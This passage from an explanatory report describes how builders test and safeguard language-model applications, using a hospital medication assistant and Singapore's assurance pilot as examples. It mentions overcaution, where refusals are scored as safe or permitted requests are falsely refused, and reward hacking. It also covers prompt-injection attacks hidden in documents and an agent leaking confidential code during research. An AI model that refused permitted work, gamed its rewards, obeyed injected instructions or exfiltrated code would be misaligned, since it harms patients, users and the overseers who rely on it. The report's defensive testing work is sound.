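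Anthropic's reply is probably more relevant to application builders than to voters, because builders normally use the developer interface. If that interface lacks some safeguards, the builder's product will lack them too unless the builder adds its own. In that case, favourable test results from the model developer's chat service could make the product look safer than it is.

### The people who use it

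Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied how ordinary people fare when they rely on a model for medical advice. They gave 1,298 UK adults short descriptions of a patient and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Three doctors had written the ten descriptions and agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

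The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

The transcripts show where the loss occurred. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out symptoms. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with an incomplete description. People also often failed to pick the right suggestion from those the model offered. The models made mistakes too. Two users described symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in almost the same words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

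Bean and colleagues then checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted this. They scored the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely uncorrelated with real users' success rates, which were sometimes below 20% even where the models scored above 80%. They also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, but they did poorly on different cases than people did.

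The trial used models from 2024, which are well behind current ones. Newer models may be better at asking for missing symptoms, though Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on benchmarks will carry over to real users. The trial's exact figures are therefore a poor guide to a product built today. The mistakes people made depend less on the model, because a patient who doesn't know that a stiff neck matters may not mention it to any chatbot.

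The hospital assistant avoids part of this problem because it reads the patient's record instead of relying on the patient's description, and a professional checks its draft. But Bean and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors with a language model did only marginally better at diagnosis than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. So a builder can't assume that a doctor and a model together will be at least as accurate as the better of the two alone.

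Users also differ in how much a given answer can hurt them. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), three models answered general questions about health and money, and another model rated the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. The answers scored about 5 ("safe") when the rater had no information about the user, but about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when it was given the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with a chronic illness, little money and nobody to help. For users with few vulnerabilities, the scores stayed level or rose slightly.

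Giving the model facts about the user narrowed the gap but did not close it. Kempermann and colleagues added up to five personal facts to each question, chosen either because professionals considered them relevant or because users said they would probably mention them. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose to almost 4, still about a point below the rating without a profile.

The size of these effects is uncertain, because Kempermann and colleagues did not check the rating model against human experts. The model may also give every answer a lower score when the person is described as ill and poor, even if the advice is no worse for them. Still, the direction of the effects is plausible and matches clinical experience. For example, advice to take a common painkiller is harmless for most people but risky for someone on a blood thinner. A hospital whose patients are mostly old and take eight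 medicines each can therefore learn little from a developer's average score for health answers.

### What incident reports add

Tests cover only the situations that somebody thought of, so reports of actual harm are a useful check. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents in which AI harmed a child or plausibly could have. They assigned each incident one main failure. In 779 incidents (59%), that failure lay in how people had deployed, governed or relied on the system. The main failure was misuse in 297 incidents, the model's technical behaviour in 196 and the handling of private data in 59. Jiao and colleagues conclude that evaluating models is necessary but cannot by itself anticipate the most commonly reported harms.

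The counts can't be read as rates, because nobody knows how many times children used these systems without an incident. Journalists and regulators are also more likely to report a dramatic event than a slow one. Jiao and colleagues recorded only the failure closest to the harm, which may overstate the share of deployment failures and misuse relative to earlier weaknesses in the model. Two coders agreed only moderately on the type of failure, and Jiao and colleagues call their findings on this provisional. The dataset doesn't record the systems' benchmark scores, so it can't establish that they were "safe by benchmark", as the paper's title says.

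A single label can also hide how a failure happened. In 2025, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues classify this as a reliability failure of the system. They add that the error was ordinary and became serious because nobody had to confirm the alarm before an armed response. A confirmation step might have prevented the harm even without better accuracy, which would have made such events rarer.

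Incident reports are more useful as a source of failures to look for. Jiao and colleagues point out that safety tests usually judge one reply at a time, so they can miss a child's growing dependence on a companion chatbot over several weeks. The most common failure in their collection was using a system in a setting where it broke expectations about safety or age. In a hospital, the equivalent might be a children's ward, where doses depend on body weight, using an assistant built for adult patients. The model developer's results would not show that the ward had done this.

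### Which results carry over best and worst

Results about ability carry over best. When Feng and colleagues changed the harness, the median model's success on the harmless tasks varied by about 4 points and its harm rate by about 9. Success may have varied little partly because most models completed nearly all the harmless tasks, which left little room for change. Evidence that a model *can* do something dangerous carries over especially well, because one success is enough to prove the ability, and the builder then has to explain what in the product prevents it. A failed test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the failure may partly reflect the tools the developer used. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, completed 52% of the harmless tasks in one harness and 68% in another.

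Large differences between models carry over fairly well from one harness to another. The two weaker Qwen models had the highest harm rates in every harness, and either Qwen3.8-Max or Claude Opus 4.8 always had the lowest. Results from one harness are therefore good enough for drawing up a shortlist, but GLM-5.3 is a reason not to rely on them for more than that. Its excellent result in one harness would have badly misled anyone who used the model in Codex.

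Specific rates of harm, refusal or error measured in a model's tests carry over poorly to an application, because the builder's instructions, permissions, filters and search tools can change them. The builder can still use a known weakness as a warning. If a model often obeys instructions hidden in documents, the hospital's software company should expect the same problem with scanned letters until its own tests of the finished assistant show otherwise.

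Exam scores are a poor guide to what people achieve with a model's help. Bean and colleagues found that a higher exam score did not reliably mean that users would do better. The gap between users' results and the model's own was not constant, so a builder cannot estimate users' results by subtracting a fixed amount, such as 60 points, from the model's score.

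## From model failures to hazards and safeguards in an application

Suppose a developer reports that its model sometimes overlooks details in long documents. To act on this warning, the builder of the hospital assistant has to work out which patients the weakness could harm, how, and what could stop the error before it harms them. Safety engineers have several methods for tracing how an error could lead to harm. The methods start from different points, so each tends to reveal causes that the others miss.

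### Down from a hazard, up from a part

In *fault tree analysis*, engineers start from a known hazard and work down to its causes. They write the event they want to prevent at the top, for example a patient going home with a list that lacks a blood thinner. They put the events that could cause it below, joined by "and" if all have to happen and by "or" if any one is enough. In the hospital, the patient goes home with such a list only if the draft omits the drug, *and* the program that compares drafts with the pharmacy's records raises no flag, *and* the pharmacist approves the draft. The draft may omit the drug because the model missed it *or* because the application never fetched the page that mentions it.

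A tree like this shows whether one fault alone could cause the hazard. McDermid and colleagues call such a fault a single point of failure, and designers try to remove all of them. The tree can also show that a design has fewer safeguards than it seems to. For example, the comparison program might save time by using the pages the application has already fetched instead of querying the pharmacy directly. One failed search would then remove the drug from both the draft and the comparison, leaving the pharmacist as the only safeguard.

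Engineers can also assign a probability to each event and calculate the probability of the event at the top of the tree. Alexander considers the validity of that figure deeply questionable. He thinks the value of the exercise is what engineers learn about the system while doing it.

*Failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA) works in the opposite direction. Engineers take each part, list the ways it can fail, and trace each failure to its effect on the system. If the record search returns an earlier admission, the assistant may list medicines that the patient stopped taking last year. If the printer cuts off the second page, the patient gets half a list, however good the model is. The method works better for a valve, which can stick open or shut, than for a language model, which can fail in more ways than anyone could list. Evaluation results give engineers at least some failure modes to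 enter for the model.

### Guidewords and deviation classes

In a *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP), a team goes through the system's intended functions one at a time and uses a fixed set of guidewords to imagine how each could go wrong, so it can begin without a list of known failures. McDermid and colleagues give four guidewords for flows, such as liquid in a pipe: *omission* (nothing arrives when it should), *commission* (something arrives when it shouldn't), *too much*, and *other than* (the wrong substance arrives). The team then considers whether the failure of any part could cause each deviation, and whether the deviation could contribute to a hazard.

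The same words work fairly well for the medicines that "flow" onto a discharge list. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) suggests that AI may need more of them, such as "is a lie", "is biased" and "is offensive". It also notes that OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper can add phrases nobody spoke, which in medical record keeping can produce wrong lists of prescribed drugs. The word "commission" covers this in principle, but a team used to analysing pumps might not consider that a component could make things up.

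McDermid and colleagues would like to use HAZOP to connect model evaluation with the analysis of applications. Their proposal has roughly four steps:

1. Researchers identify a general way in which models go wrong. One is *distribution shift*, in which the data a model meets in use differ from its training data. Another is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing what its designers wanted.
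2. They describe this as a "deviation class". It is a general means of causing failures, as metal fatigue is for machines, and not yet a specific failure such as a broken axle.
3. The engineers of a particular application consider how the class could show up there.
4. They narrow the question until they reach a definite hazard, and then choose a safeguard.

Their example is a self-driving car that crosses from France into Germany. The engineers first ask whether the change in road infrastructure could lead the car to take an unsafe path. This question is too general, so they then ask whether the two countries have different signs that could add to the risk. Where the signs look the same, they check that the signs also have the same meaning, and the same size so that the car can recognise them from the same distance.

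In the hospital, the shift might be in vocabulary. A common painkiller is called acetaminophen in American texts but paracetamol in British ones. If the model had learned mostly from American texts, a British hospital would want to know whether it treats the two names as one drug, because a patient whose list included both could take a double dose. A current model very probably knows this pair, so the question matters more for rarer drugs and local brand names. The builder can now test for this specific form of "distribution shift". An obvious safeguard is a program that looks up each drug's active ingredient and flags duplicates.

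McDermid and colleagues suggest that deriving the classes from the results of model testing, red teaming and field trials may work better. They acknowledge that, with either approach, it is hard to say what a general-purpose model is deviating from.

The difficulty is smaller inside an application because the builder can specify that the list must contain every medicine the patient should take after discharge, at the right dose, and nothing else. Doctors may disagree about a particular drug, but most deviations from this specification would be clear enough. Deviation classes could therefore be useful prompts for the hospital's engineers, even without a precise definition of deviation for the model alone. The engineers would still not know whether the set of classes was complete.

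A first analysis of the hospital assistant might look like this:

| Guideword | Model failure | Hazard | Evidence the developer may have | Safeguard needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Overlooks a drug that a long record mentions once | List lacks a blood thinner | Tests of finding facts in long documents | Program that compares the draft with the pharmacy's own records |
| Commission | Includes a drug that the ward stopped | Patient restarts a harmful drug | Tests of tracking changes through a long text | The same program, with a check of stop dates |
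| Too much | Copies the dose from before the ward halved it | Overdose | Scores on medical questions, which are only loosely relevant | Check against the latest prescription and fixed dose limits |
| Other than | Confuses two drugs with similar names | Patient takes the wrong drug | Scores on medical questions | Reason for each drug shown beside its name |
| "Is a lie" | Adds a plausible drug that is nowhere in the record | Patient takes a drug nobody prescribed | Measured rates of invented statements | Link from every line to a record entry; lines without one blocked |
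| Other than, through an attack | Follows an instruction hidden in a scanned letter | Wrong drug or dose | Tests with instructions hidden in documents | No changes based on a letter alone without a pharmacist's approval |

Since failure rates from model tests carry over poorly to an application, the developer's evidence mainly helps the builder decide which rows to examine first. Several rows include some form of the comparison with the pharmacy's records. Reusing this comparison saves work, but a bug in that one small program could expose patients to several hazards at once, which is another reason to give the program a high integrity level.

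### Harm without a broken part

Many of the worst recent accidents involved parts that worked as specified but interacted in ways nobody expected. Bloomfield and Rushby's examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, though they note that a failed part also played a role in some such accidents. Engineers who look only for failed parts can miss these interactions. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA) to find them.

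In STPA, engineers treat safety as a problem of control. They first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Next they draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, including people, software and managers, and what feedback each controller gets. They then go through every control action, which is any command or decision that affects a process, and look for four ways in which it could be unsafe:

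- The controller doesn't give it when someone needs it.
- The controller gives it and it causes harm.
- It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order.
- It lasts too long or stops too soon.

Finally, the engineers work out why each of these might happen.

In the hospital, approving a draft is one of the pharmacist's control actions. The patient may go home without a list if the pharmacist doesn't approve any draft, or take the wrong medicine if the pharmacist approves a wrong one. The other two cases are easier to overlook. The pharmacist might approve a correct draft at noon, before an afternoon blood test leads a doctor to change a dose. Or the approval might remain valid after the change, so that a nurse prints the old list in the evening. In both cases the model wrote an accurate draft and the pharmacist checked it properly. The fault tree above doesn't cover these cases, because its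 first branch requires a bad draft. A sensible safeguard would be to cancel the approval automatically whenever the prescriptions change.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to a frontier AI system. In its scenario, taken from a published safety case sketch, an AI company lets a language-model agent run research experiments although nobody knows how far to trust it. The paper analyses the danger that the agent might send confidential code outside the company. It lists six kinds of loss and analyses one of them further, examining four unsafe control actions in detail.

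Some of the causes were technical, such as a software bug in a reset command and a missing signal to confirm that the reset had worked. Others were human or organisational, such as security staff who might detect a problem but lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research managers wanted to finish urgent work. No test of the model would reveal that weakness. A hospital could have the same problem if a pharmacist wanted to suspend the assistant and a manager was worried about delayed discharges.

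Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that unstructured methods, such as workshops and expert discussions, may miss. However, nobody analysed the same system with an unstructured method for comparison, so the study does not show that such methods would miss these causes. The original sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, so its gaps are only weak evidence against those methods. Mylius also worked from a description in a paper rather than a company's real system, and acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes.

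Some evidence comes from other systems. Mylius reports that in a Google pilot on keeping online services running, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Finding these earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a case closer to the hospital one, in which an STPA of a machine-learning system for monitoring prescription drugs uncovered hazards that nobody had recognised before.

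A full analysis takes a lot of work, and McDermid and colleagues doubt that people can do it by hand fast enough to keep up with general-purpose AI. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, a 2025 position paper, argues that language models could reduce that work enough to make hazard analysis routine. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool in which ordinary software creates a slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action, and a language model has to fill each slot or justify leaving it empty. The model therefore can't skip a case without explanation, though it can still fill a slot badly. Alexander is wary of such uses, because nobody can tell from a finished hazard list how much its makers learned about the system. A builder could reasonably use a model to extend a list that its own engineers had drawn up, but engineers who relied on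 a generated list alone would learn little about the system.

### Safeguards outside the model

Once the builder knows the routes to harm, it must decide where to block them. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish three classical strategies. *Fault avoidance* means building a system with few or no faults, which flight-control engineers achieve by understanding the design almost completely. *Fault tolerance* means expecting faults and catching the resulting errors before they do harm. *Failure management and resilience* means limiting the damage from a failure and recovering afterwards.

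Bloomfield and Rushby think nobody understands trained networks well enough to rely on fault avoidance, so they rely mainly on fault tolerance. They call this the *dependability perspective*, in contrast to the *trustworthiness perspective*, in which developers try to make the model itself safe through training, testing and built-in guardrails. They see some merit in both and describe a spectrum between them. In a later position paper, *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they write more bluntly that AI components in systems such as self-driving cars must be treated as untrusted black boxes, which other components check from outside while the system runs.

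Their main safeguard is a *guard*, a component that checks what the AI proposes and can step in. Ideally it is conventional software, simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly. Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An AI system flies it, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position and a conventional guidance system takes over if it strays. The safety case then depends on the guard, not on how well the AI flies inside the block.

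This works because the guard can measure the aircraft's position without AI. A guard for a self-driving car has to locate pedestrians, which usually takes AI. The hospital assistant falls between these two cases. Pharmacy records are structured data, so a simple program can check that every current prescription appears on the draft and that each dose is within limits. But it can't interpret a surgeon's note to restart the blood thinner on Friday if there has been no bleeding. Simple checks help least with notes like this, which are why the hospital wanted a language model. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that checks on systems built around language models will probably involve more AI.

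A guard can also step in too often. Discharge lists differ from ward prescriptions for good reasons, such as when patients switch from injections to tablets. If the program flagged every difference, pharmacists would soon learn to click past them. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a similar problem with emergency braking in cars and recommend the layered approach of nuclear power stations, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range, and a shutdown system of much higher quality acts only when the others have failed. In the hospital, a second AI model could check each draft against the notes and send doubtful ones back for redrafting. The builder wouldn't need to prove that this model was reliable, because its job would be to keep the strict program's flags rare enough for people to take them seriously.

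A simpler safeguard is to limit the conditions in which the product operates. Engineers of self-driving cars call the permitted conditions an *operational design domain*, and a car might be approved for motorways but not for city streets. The hospital could restrict the assistant to adult patients with complete electronic records and have staff write the lists for all other patients by hand. The application must then reliably recognise a patient outside these limits. Age and ward are entries in a database, so ordinary software can check them and prevent an assistant built for adult patients from being used on the children's ward.

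Human review is probably the first safeguard builders consider. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely. Reviewers can also misunderstand how the system works. In 1989, the left engine of a British Midland 737-400 broke a fan blade and smoke filled the cabin. The pilots knew earlier 737s, in which the cabin's air came from the right engine, so they shut down the right engine, which was working, even though several instruments correctly showed a problem with the left. The left engine then failed completely, and 47 people died.

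A pharmacist could make a similar mistake after an update. If the old version of the assistant marked every drug that the ward had stopped and the new version doesn't, the pharmacist could take an unmarked list to mean that no drugs had been stopped. The builder should therefore tell reviewers what the update changed, and show the relevant record entry beside each line so that they can check it without guessing how the assistant works.

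Bloomfield and Rushby call the alignment of opaque models intractable, which is a stronger claim than they need for their argument. Halving a model's omissions still leaves the guards half as many to catch, even if nobody can prove the exact rate. The dependability perspective is more convincing as a rule about what builders may rely on. If they can't show how often the model fails, they shouldn't let a patient's safety depend on it alone.

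### Why two checks may be little better than one

Engineers add safeguards in layers because a second check should catch what the first one misses. How much it helps depends on whether the two fail on the same cases:

*share of errors both miss = share the first misses × share of those that the second also misses*

Suppose that two checks each miss 10% of faulty drafts. Among 1,000 faulty drafts, the results could be:

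| How the checks' misses are related | Share both miss | Faulty drafts that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: the second misses 10% of what the first missed | 1% | 10 |
| Partly shared: the second misses half of what the first missed | 5% | 50 |
| Identical: both miss the same drafts | 10% | 100 |

In the last case, the second check adds nothing. Engineers call it a *common-cause failure* when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. A builder who measured each check separately would find the same 10% in all three cases, and could be wrong about the combination by a factor of ten.

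Engineers had this problem long before language models. In the 1980s, some hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a majority vote on the results. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the idea with 27 programs that students at two universities had written without consulting each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Of the 27 programs, 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of a million test cases. But the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent, and on some cases eight failed at once.

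Programs written by AI coding agents also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to coding agents from several companies and tested the 48 programs that passed a first screening. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. Many had made the same geometrical mistake, even in different programming languages. Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. However, one very bad program accounts for more than half of the first figure, and the other 47 averaged about 173. Voting was therefore better at overruling one poor program than at correcting a mistake that many programs shared.

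*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) estimated that, across 224 programming problems, voting among three or five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when all the programs came from the same model. Switching to another model helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. A builder who asks the same model to "check your work" with a new prompt should therefore expect only a modest gain.

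Models that judge text also share errors, though judging text is a different task from writing programs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared language models with "decision models", which choose among fixed answers and write no text, on about 5,000 judgements of essays, chatbot replies and other material. The language models repeated more than 85% of a decision model's most confident errors, whereas independent errors would have matched only about half the time. Combining the two kinds of model improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge. Some of the shared "errors" may reflect unstated habits of the human graders, so the true overlap could be smaller.

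As models improve, a second model that checks the first one's output should have fewer errors to catch, but it may catch a smaller share of them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

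Shared training data is a likely cause of correlated failures. McDermid and colleagues expect two "different" models trained on the same data to have similar limitations, and have the same concern when a builder adapts one model both to do a job and to check the result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that forecasting errors were strongly correlated (0.74 to 0.82) among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It lists overlapping training data first among the possible explanations, followed by similar fine-tuning and similar architecture, but the correlations can't show which is responsible, and the builder's calculation is the same whichever it is.

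Independence is also hard to prove. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can establish it at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require. The builder can much more easily show that two checks are not independent, by planting errors in a few hundred drafts, running both checks, and counting how many errors get past both. If each check misses 10% of the errors and 6% get past both, the builder should use 6% in its analysis instead of the 1% that independence would imply.

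*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that models of different design can also fail together if they all judge the same faulty evidence. If a family doctor prescribed a drug that never reached the hospital's records, the assistant will leave it out, a second model will find nothing wrong, and the comparison program will report a perfect match. A pharmacist who checks the draft against the same records will approve it. To catch the error, someone has to use a different source, for example by phoning the family doctor or asking the patient what they take at home.

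## Testing the finished application

The builder of the hospital assistant has planned several safeguards, but can so far only predict that they will work together. To find out whether they do, the builder has to test the whole assistant, from the records it searches to the list that reaches the pharmacist.

### Starting from the job

Model evaluators can often start with an existing benchmark, but someone testing an application has to start with the job it does. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, illustrates this with the false statements an AI might make up. A general-purpose model might make up a historical fact, while a customer-service chatbot might make up a refund policy. An agent that handles refunds might issue the wrong refund or report a payment it never made. The institute also advises evaluators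 to reproduce the live product's tools, filters and memory in an isolated copy, so that tests can't affect real services.

Resaro's *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application* describes such a test step by step. Resaro, a testing company, examined a search assistant on the website of Singapore Airlines. It used 2,800 questions. About two-thirds were fully synthetic, and the rest were altered versions of the airline's own test questions, with misspellings and synonyms. A language model broke each answer into separate claims, and a judge model compared these with the claims in a correct answer:

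*precision = claims in the answer that the correct answer supports ÷ all claims in the answer*

*recall = claims in the correct answer that the assistant included ÷ all claims in the correct answer*

Resaro then tested the application's parts by measuring whether the search had fetched all the necessary documents, whether it had also fetched irrelevant ones, and whether the model's claims were supported by the documents it received. An invented claim and an irrelevant document both lower precision, but they need different fixes.

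Suppose a patient should go home with ten medicines, and the hospital assistant lists nine of them and nothing else. Its precision is 100% and its recall is 90%, whether the missing medicine is a vitamin tablet or insulin. Resaro acknowledges this weakness and suggests that future tests give more weight to the most important claims.

### Singapore's assurance pilot

The Global AI Assurance Pilot is the largest documented attempt to test applications in this way. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, launched it in February 2025. The AI Verify Foundation (2025) reports that 17 deployers worked with 16 specialist testing firms. Five of the deployers were application builders planning to supply business clients. The products included a hospital's report summariser, an airport chatbot and a bank's email generator. Sixteen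 of the 17 products were already live, though seven of those were in beta or open only to selected users. Twelve kept a person in the loop.

An outside firm had to test each application, not just the underlying model. The deployers first chose the risks that mattered most to them. Inaccurate or incomplete output was the most common concern, in 15 applications, followed by breaches of sector rules or internal policy and by harmful content, in nine each. The specific risks depended heavily on the setting. A Malaysian customer-service chatbot had to avoid offending religious and racial sensitivities, while the bank was concerned about complying with its rules on investment advice.

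Some testers started from a long list of AI risks and rated each one for the product. Others asked what mattered to the deployer and the people affected, without using a framework. The foundation found the second approach faster but harder to justify afterwards. For a hospital, the hazard analysis already identifies most of the relevant risks.

Testers simulated unusual situations for ten applications, created specific test cases for nine, red-teamed seven, and ran standard benchmarks on only five. For Changi Airport's chatbot, one firm simulated many kinds of traveller, and another made thousands of attempts to provoke harmful replies. The airport's measures included false refusals, in which the chatbot turned down requests it was meant to handle.

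Experts in the subject had to decide what counted as a failure. The foundation's example is "faithfulness", a common score for comparing an output with its source. One version checks that the source supports each statement, while another checks only that the source doesn't contradict it. If the hospital assistant added a drug that isn't in the record, the first version would catch the error, but the second might not. General scores for summaries can also give every fact equal weight, even though a wrong number of polyps can make a colonoscopy summary worthless.

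### Right answers from wrong facts

That last example came from Changi General Hospital, whose application closely resembles the discharge assistant. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025), the hospital's application reads colonoscopy and tissue reports, extracts eight key facts, and recommends when the patient should have the next examination. The hospital hoped eventually to use it at scale without a person verifying every case.

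The hospital had been scoring whole summaries with an open-source tool. The testing firm SoftServe instead checked the extracted facts and the recommendation separately against medical experts' answers, using about 100 anonymised historical reports. It also wrote the medical guideline as an ordinary program that could check whether a recommendation followed from the facts.

The application sometimes made the right recommendation despite getting a fact wrong. SoftServe thinks this is probably because several findings can lead to the same recommendation, so one error may not change it. The same error could still lead to a wrong recommendation for another patient, but a test of the final recommendation alone would have counted these cases as successes. SoftServe also found that extracting one fact at a time appeared significantly more accurate than extracting all eight at once, so the hospital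 could try extracting them separately.

SoftServe acknowledges that its sample of 100 documents could not cover the variety in such reports. Some unusual cases were also missing from its program. Other hospitals can copy the method, but because the accuracy figures are confidential, they can't tell whether the application was good enough to use without a human check.

### What the pilot left untested

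Thirteen of the 17 participants struggled to find or generate suitable test data. Confidentiality and security rules restricted access to data, to system prompts and in some cases to the application itself. In four cases, the testers could not see enough of the steps inside the application. In three cases, results were hard to repeat because the same input produced different responses.

Time was also short, with many teams spending 50 to 100 hours in total, much of it deciding what to test. Most testers ran only a few hundred cases, though two ran tens of thousands or even hundreds of thousands. Deployers left some high-priority risks for later, and nobody could use data from live operation.

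IMDA and the foundation chose not to ask for the results. This probably made companies more willing to take part, but it means the pilot is evidence about how to test applications, not about how safe the 17 products were.

### The sandbox and the Starter Kit

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. A deployer and a testing firm work together for up to three months and publish a case study. Participation is voluntary, and the AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says that results stay confidential unless the participants agree otherwise. Companies can decline to involve regulators, and nobody certifies the application at the end.

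By May 2026, the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation (2026). One was a chatbot at Changi General Hospital that junior doctors can ask about treatment guidelines and medication doses. That month, Singapore also announced a programme to accredit AI testers. The programme may help a hospital find a competent testing firm, but it does not accredit the hospital's product.

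IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) contains the advice for participants. A 2025 draft covered invented or inaccurate statements, undesirable content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. Version 1.0, published in January 2026, added bias in decisions. The builder identifies the relevant risks, sets a passing score for each, tests the application and decides whether it has passed. IMDA sets no universal passing score, because a diagnostic tool needs to be more accurate than a general enquiry service.

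IMDA distinguishes *output testing*, which treats the application as a black box, from *component testing*, which examines its parts. Testers can examine a part by itself or switch it off and see what changes. The hospital's builder could run the same 200 records with and without the comparison program. If the same number of dangerous omissions reached the pharmacist either way, the program would be adding work without improving safety.

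### A job-matching assistant in detail

*Job Matching with Personalised Insights*, a sandbox case study from 2026, gives one of the fuller public accounts of such a test. It describes a system on JobStreet, a recruitment site owned by the SEEK group, that combines traditional machine learning with a language model to show candidates how well they fit a job. When a candidate opens an advertisement, the application retrieves details from the candidate's profile and the job, and the model writes a personal explanation of the fit with advice on how to stand out. The test did not cover the separate system that decides which candidates qualify for the feature.

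SEEK and the testing firm AIDX chose four risks to test: false statements, undesirable content (including leaks of personal data), adversarial prompts and bias. AIDX used a language model to create fictional candidates in office support, information technology and hospitality, and checked the profiles by hand. SEEK paired the profiles with real job advertisements from April 2026.

AIDX prepared profiles of 100 candidates and 900 reworded versions of them to test for false statements. It split each explanation into claims, checked them against the input, and used a judge model to see whether rewording had changed the answer. A hospital could similarly replace brand names in a record with the generic names of the same drugs and check that the assistant still produces the same list.

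The bias test used about 5,000 profiles. AIDX copied candidates' profiles and changed one detail at a time, such as race, gender, style of English, or the prestige of a former employer or university. A judge model then compared the explanations. A language model can give two different answers to an identical profile, so a changed response does not confirm that the detail influenced the model, as AIDX reasons it does. A fair comparison would first measure that ordinary variation. The test left out age, religion, nationality, marital status and disability, so a good result would not have covered discrimination on those grounds.

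For the security test, AIDX hid harmful requests and ten kinds of attack in the candidates' profiles. The same kinds of attack could reach the hospital assistant through a scanned letter. A judge model scored from 1 to 5 how far the system had followed each instruction, and people reviewed the results for patterns. AIDX used only one candidate profile for each harmful prompt, so the test could easily miss attacks that work only with certain profiles.

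The project took 40 working days at AIDX and four at SEEK. SEEK ran the cases in a copy of its live environment and sent the output to AIDX for scoring, so the outside check depended partly on SEEK's own set-up.

The case study reports qualitative findings, without scores, and doesn't describe any changes SEEK made afterwards. The system often stayed mechanically on its task when it met harmful content, instead of steering the conversation away. According to the case study, a crash or timeout in many applications can also look like a successful safeguard, because no harmful answer appears. Another recruitment company could use the case study to learn how to design a test, but not to judge how well JobStreet's assistant performed.

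### GovTech's framework and the burden of testing

Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, tests its own chatbots. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) describes how the agency first adapted general lists of AI risks for use in public services. GovTech settled on three risks: undesirable content, unqualified specialist advice, and political content that could make the civil service look partisan. Builders apply only the relevant tests, so a chatbot that teaches biology does not have to refuse medical questions.

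In a pilot with two public chatbots, the agency wrote 1,600 basic prompts and used attack templates to turn them into 33,600 harder ones. It treated each chatbot as a black box and calculated a simple score:

*safety score = safe responses ÷ all test prompts*

Goh and colleagues caution that a perfect score does not mean zero risk, because the test covers only some attacks and the scoring has errors. A poor score doesn't always rule out release, since measures outside the chatbot, such as requiring users to log in, may make attacks less likely. The score also doesn't measure usefulness.

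Safety evaluations of general-purpose models often count a refusal as the safe response. This suits a public chatbot that someone asks for legal advice, but a hospital assistant that refused to draft any medication lists would get a perfect score, and staff would have to write every list themselves. If it refused to include one unfamiliar drug without saying so, the omission could injure the patient. The hospital would therefore have to change what counts as safe before it could use this score.

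Goh and colleagues also warn that their framework could inadvertently shift the burden of evaluation away from frontier model developers. They want application tests to complement developers' tests, not replace them. The concern seems justified, since a hundred builders would each have to find and work around a flaw that the developer could correct once. Small builders are also poorly equipped to look for dangerous abilities unrelated to their product.

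### Three ways to test the same application

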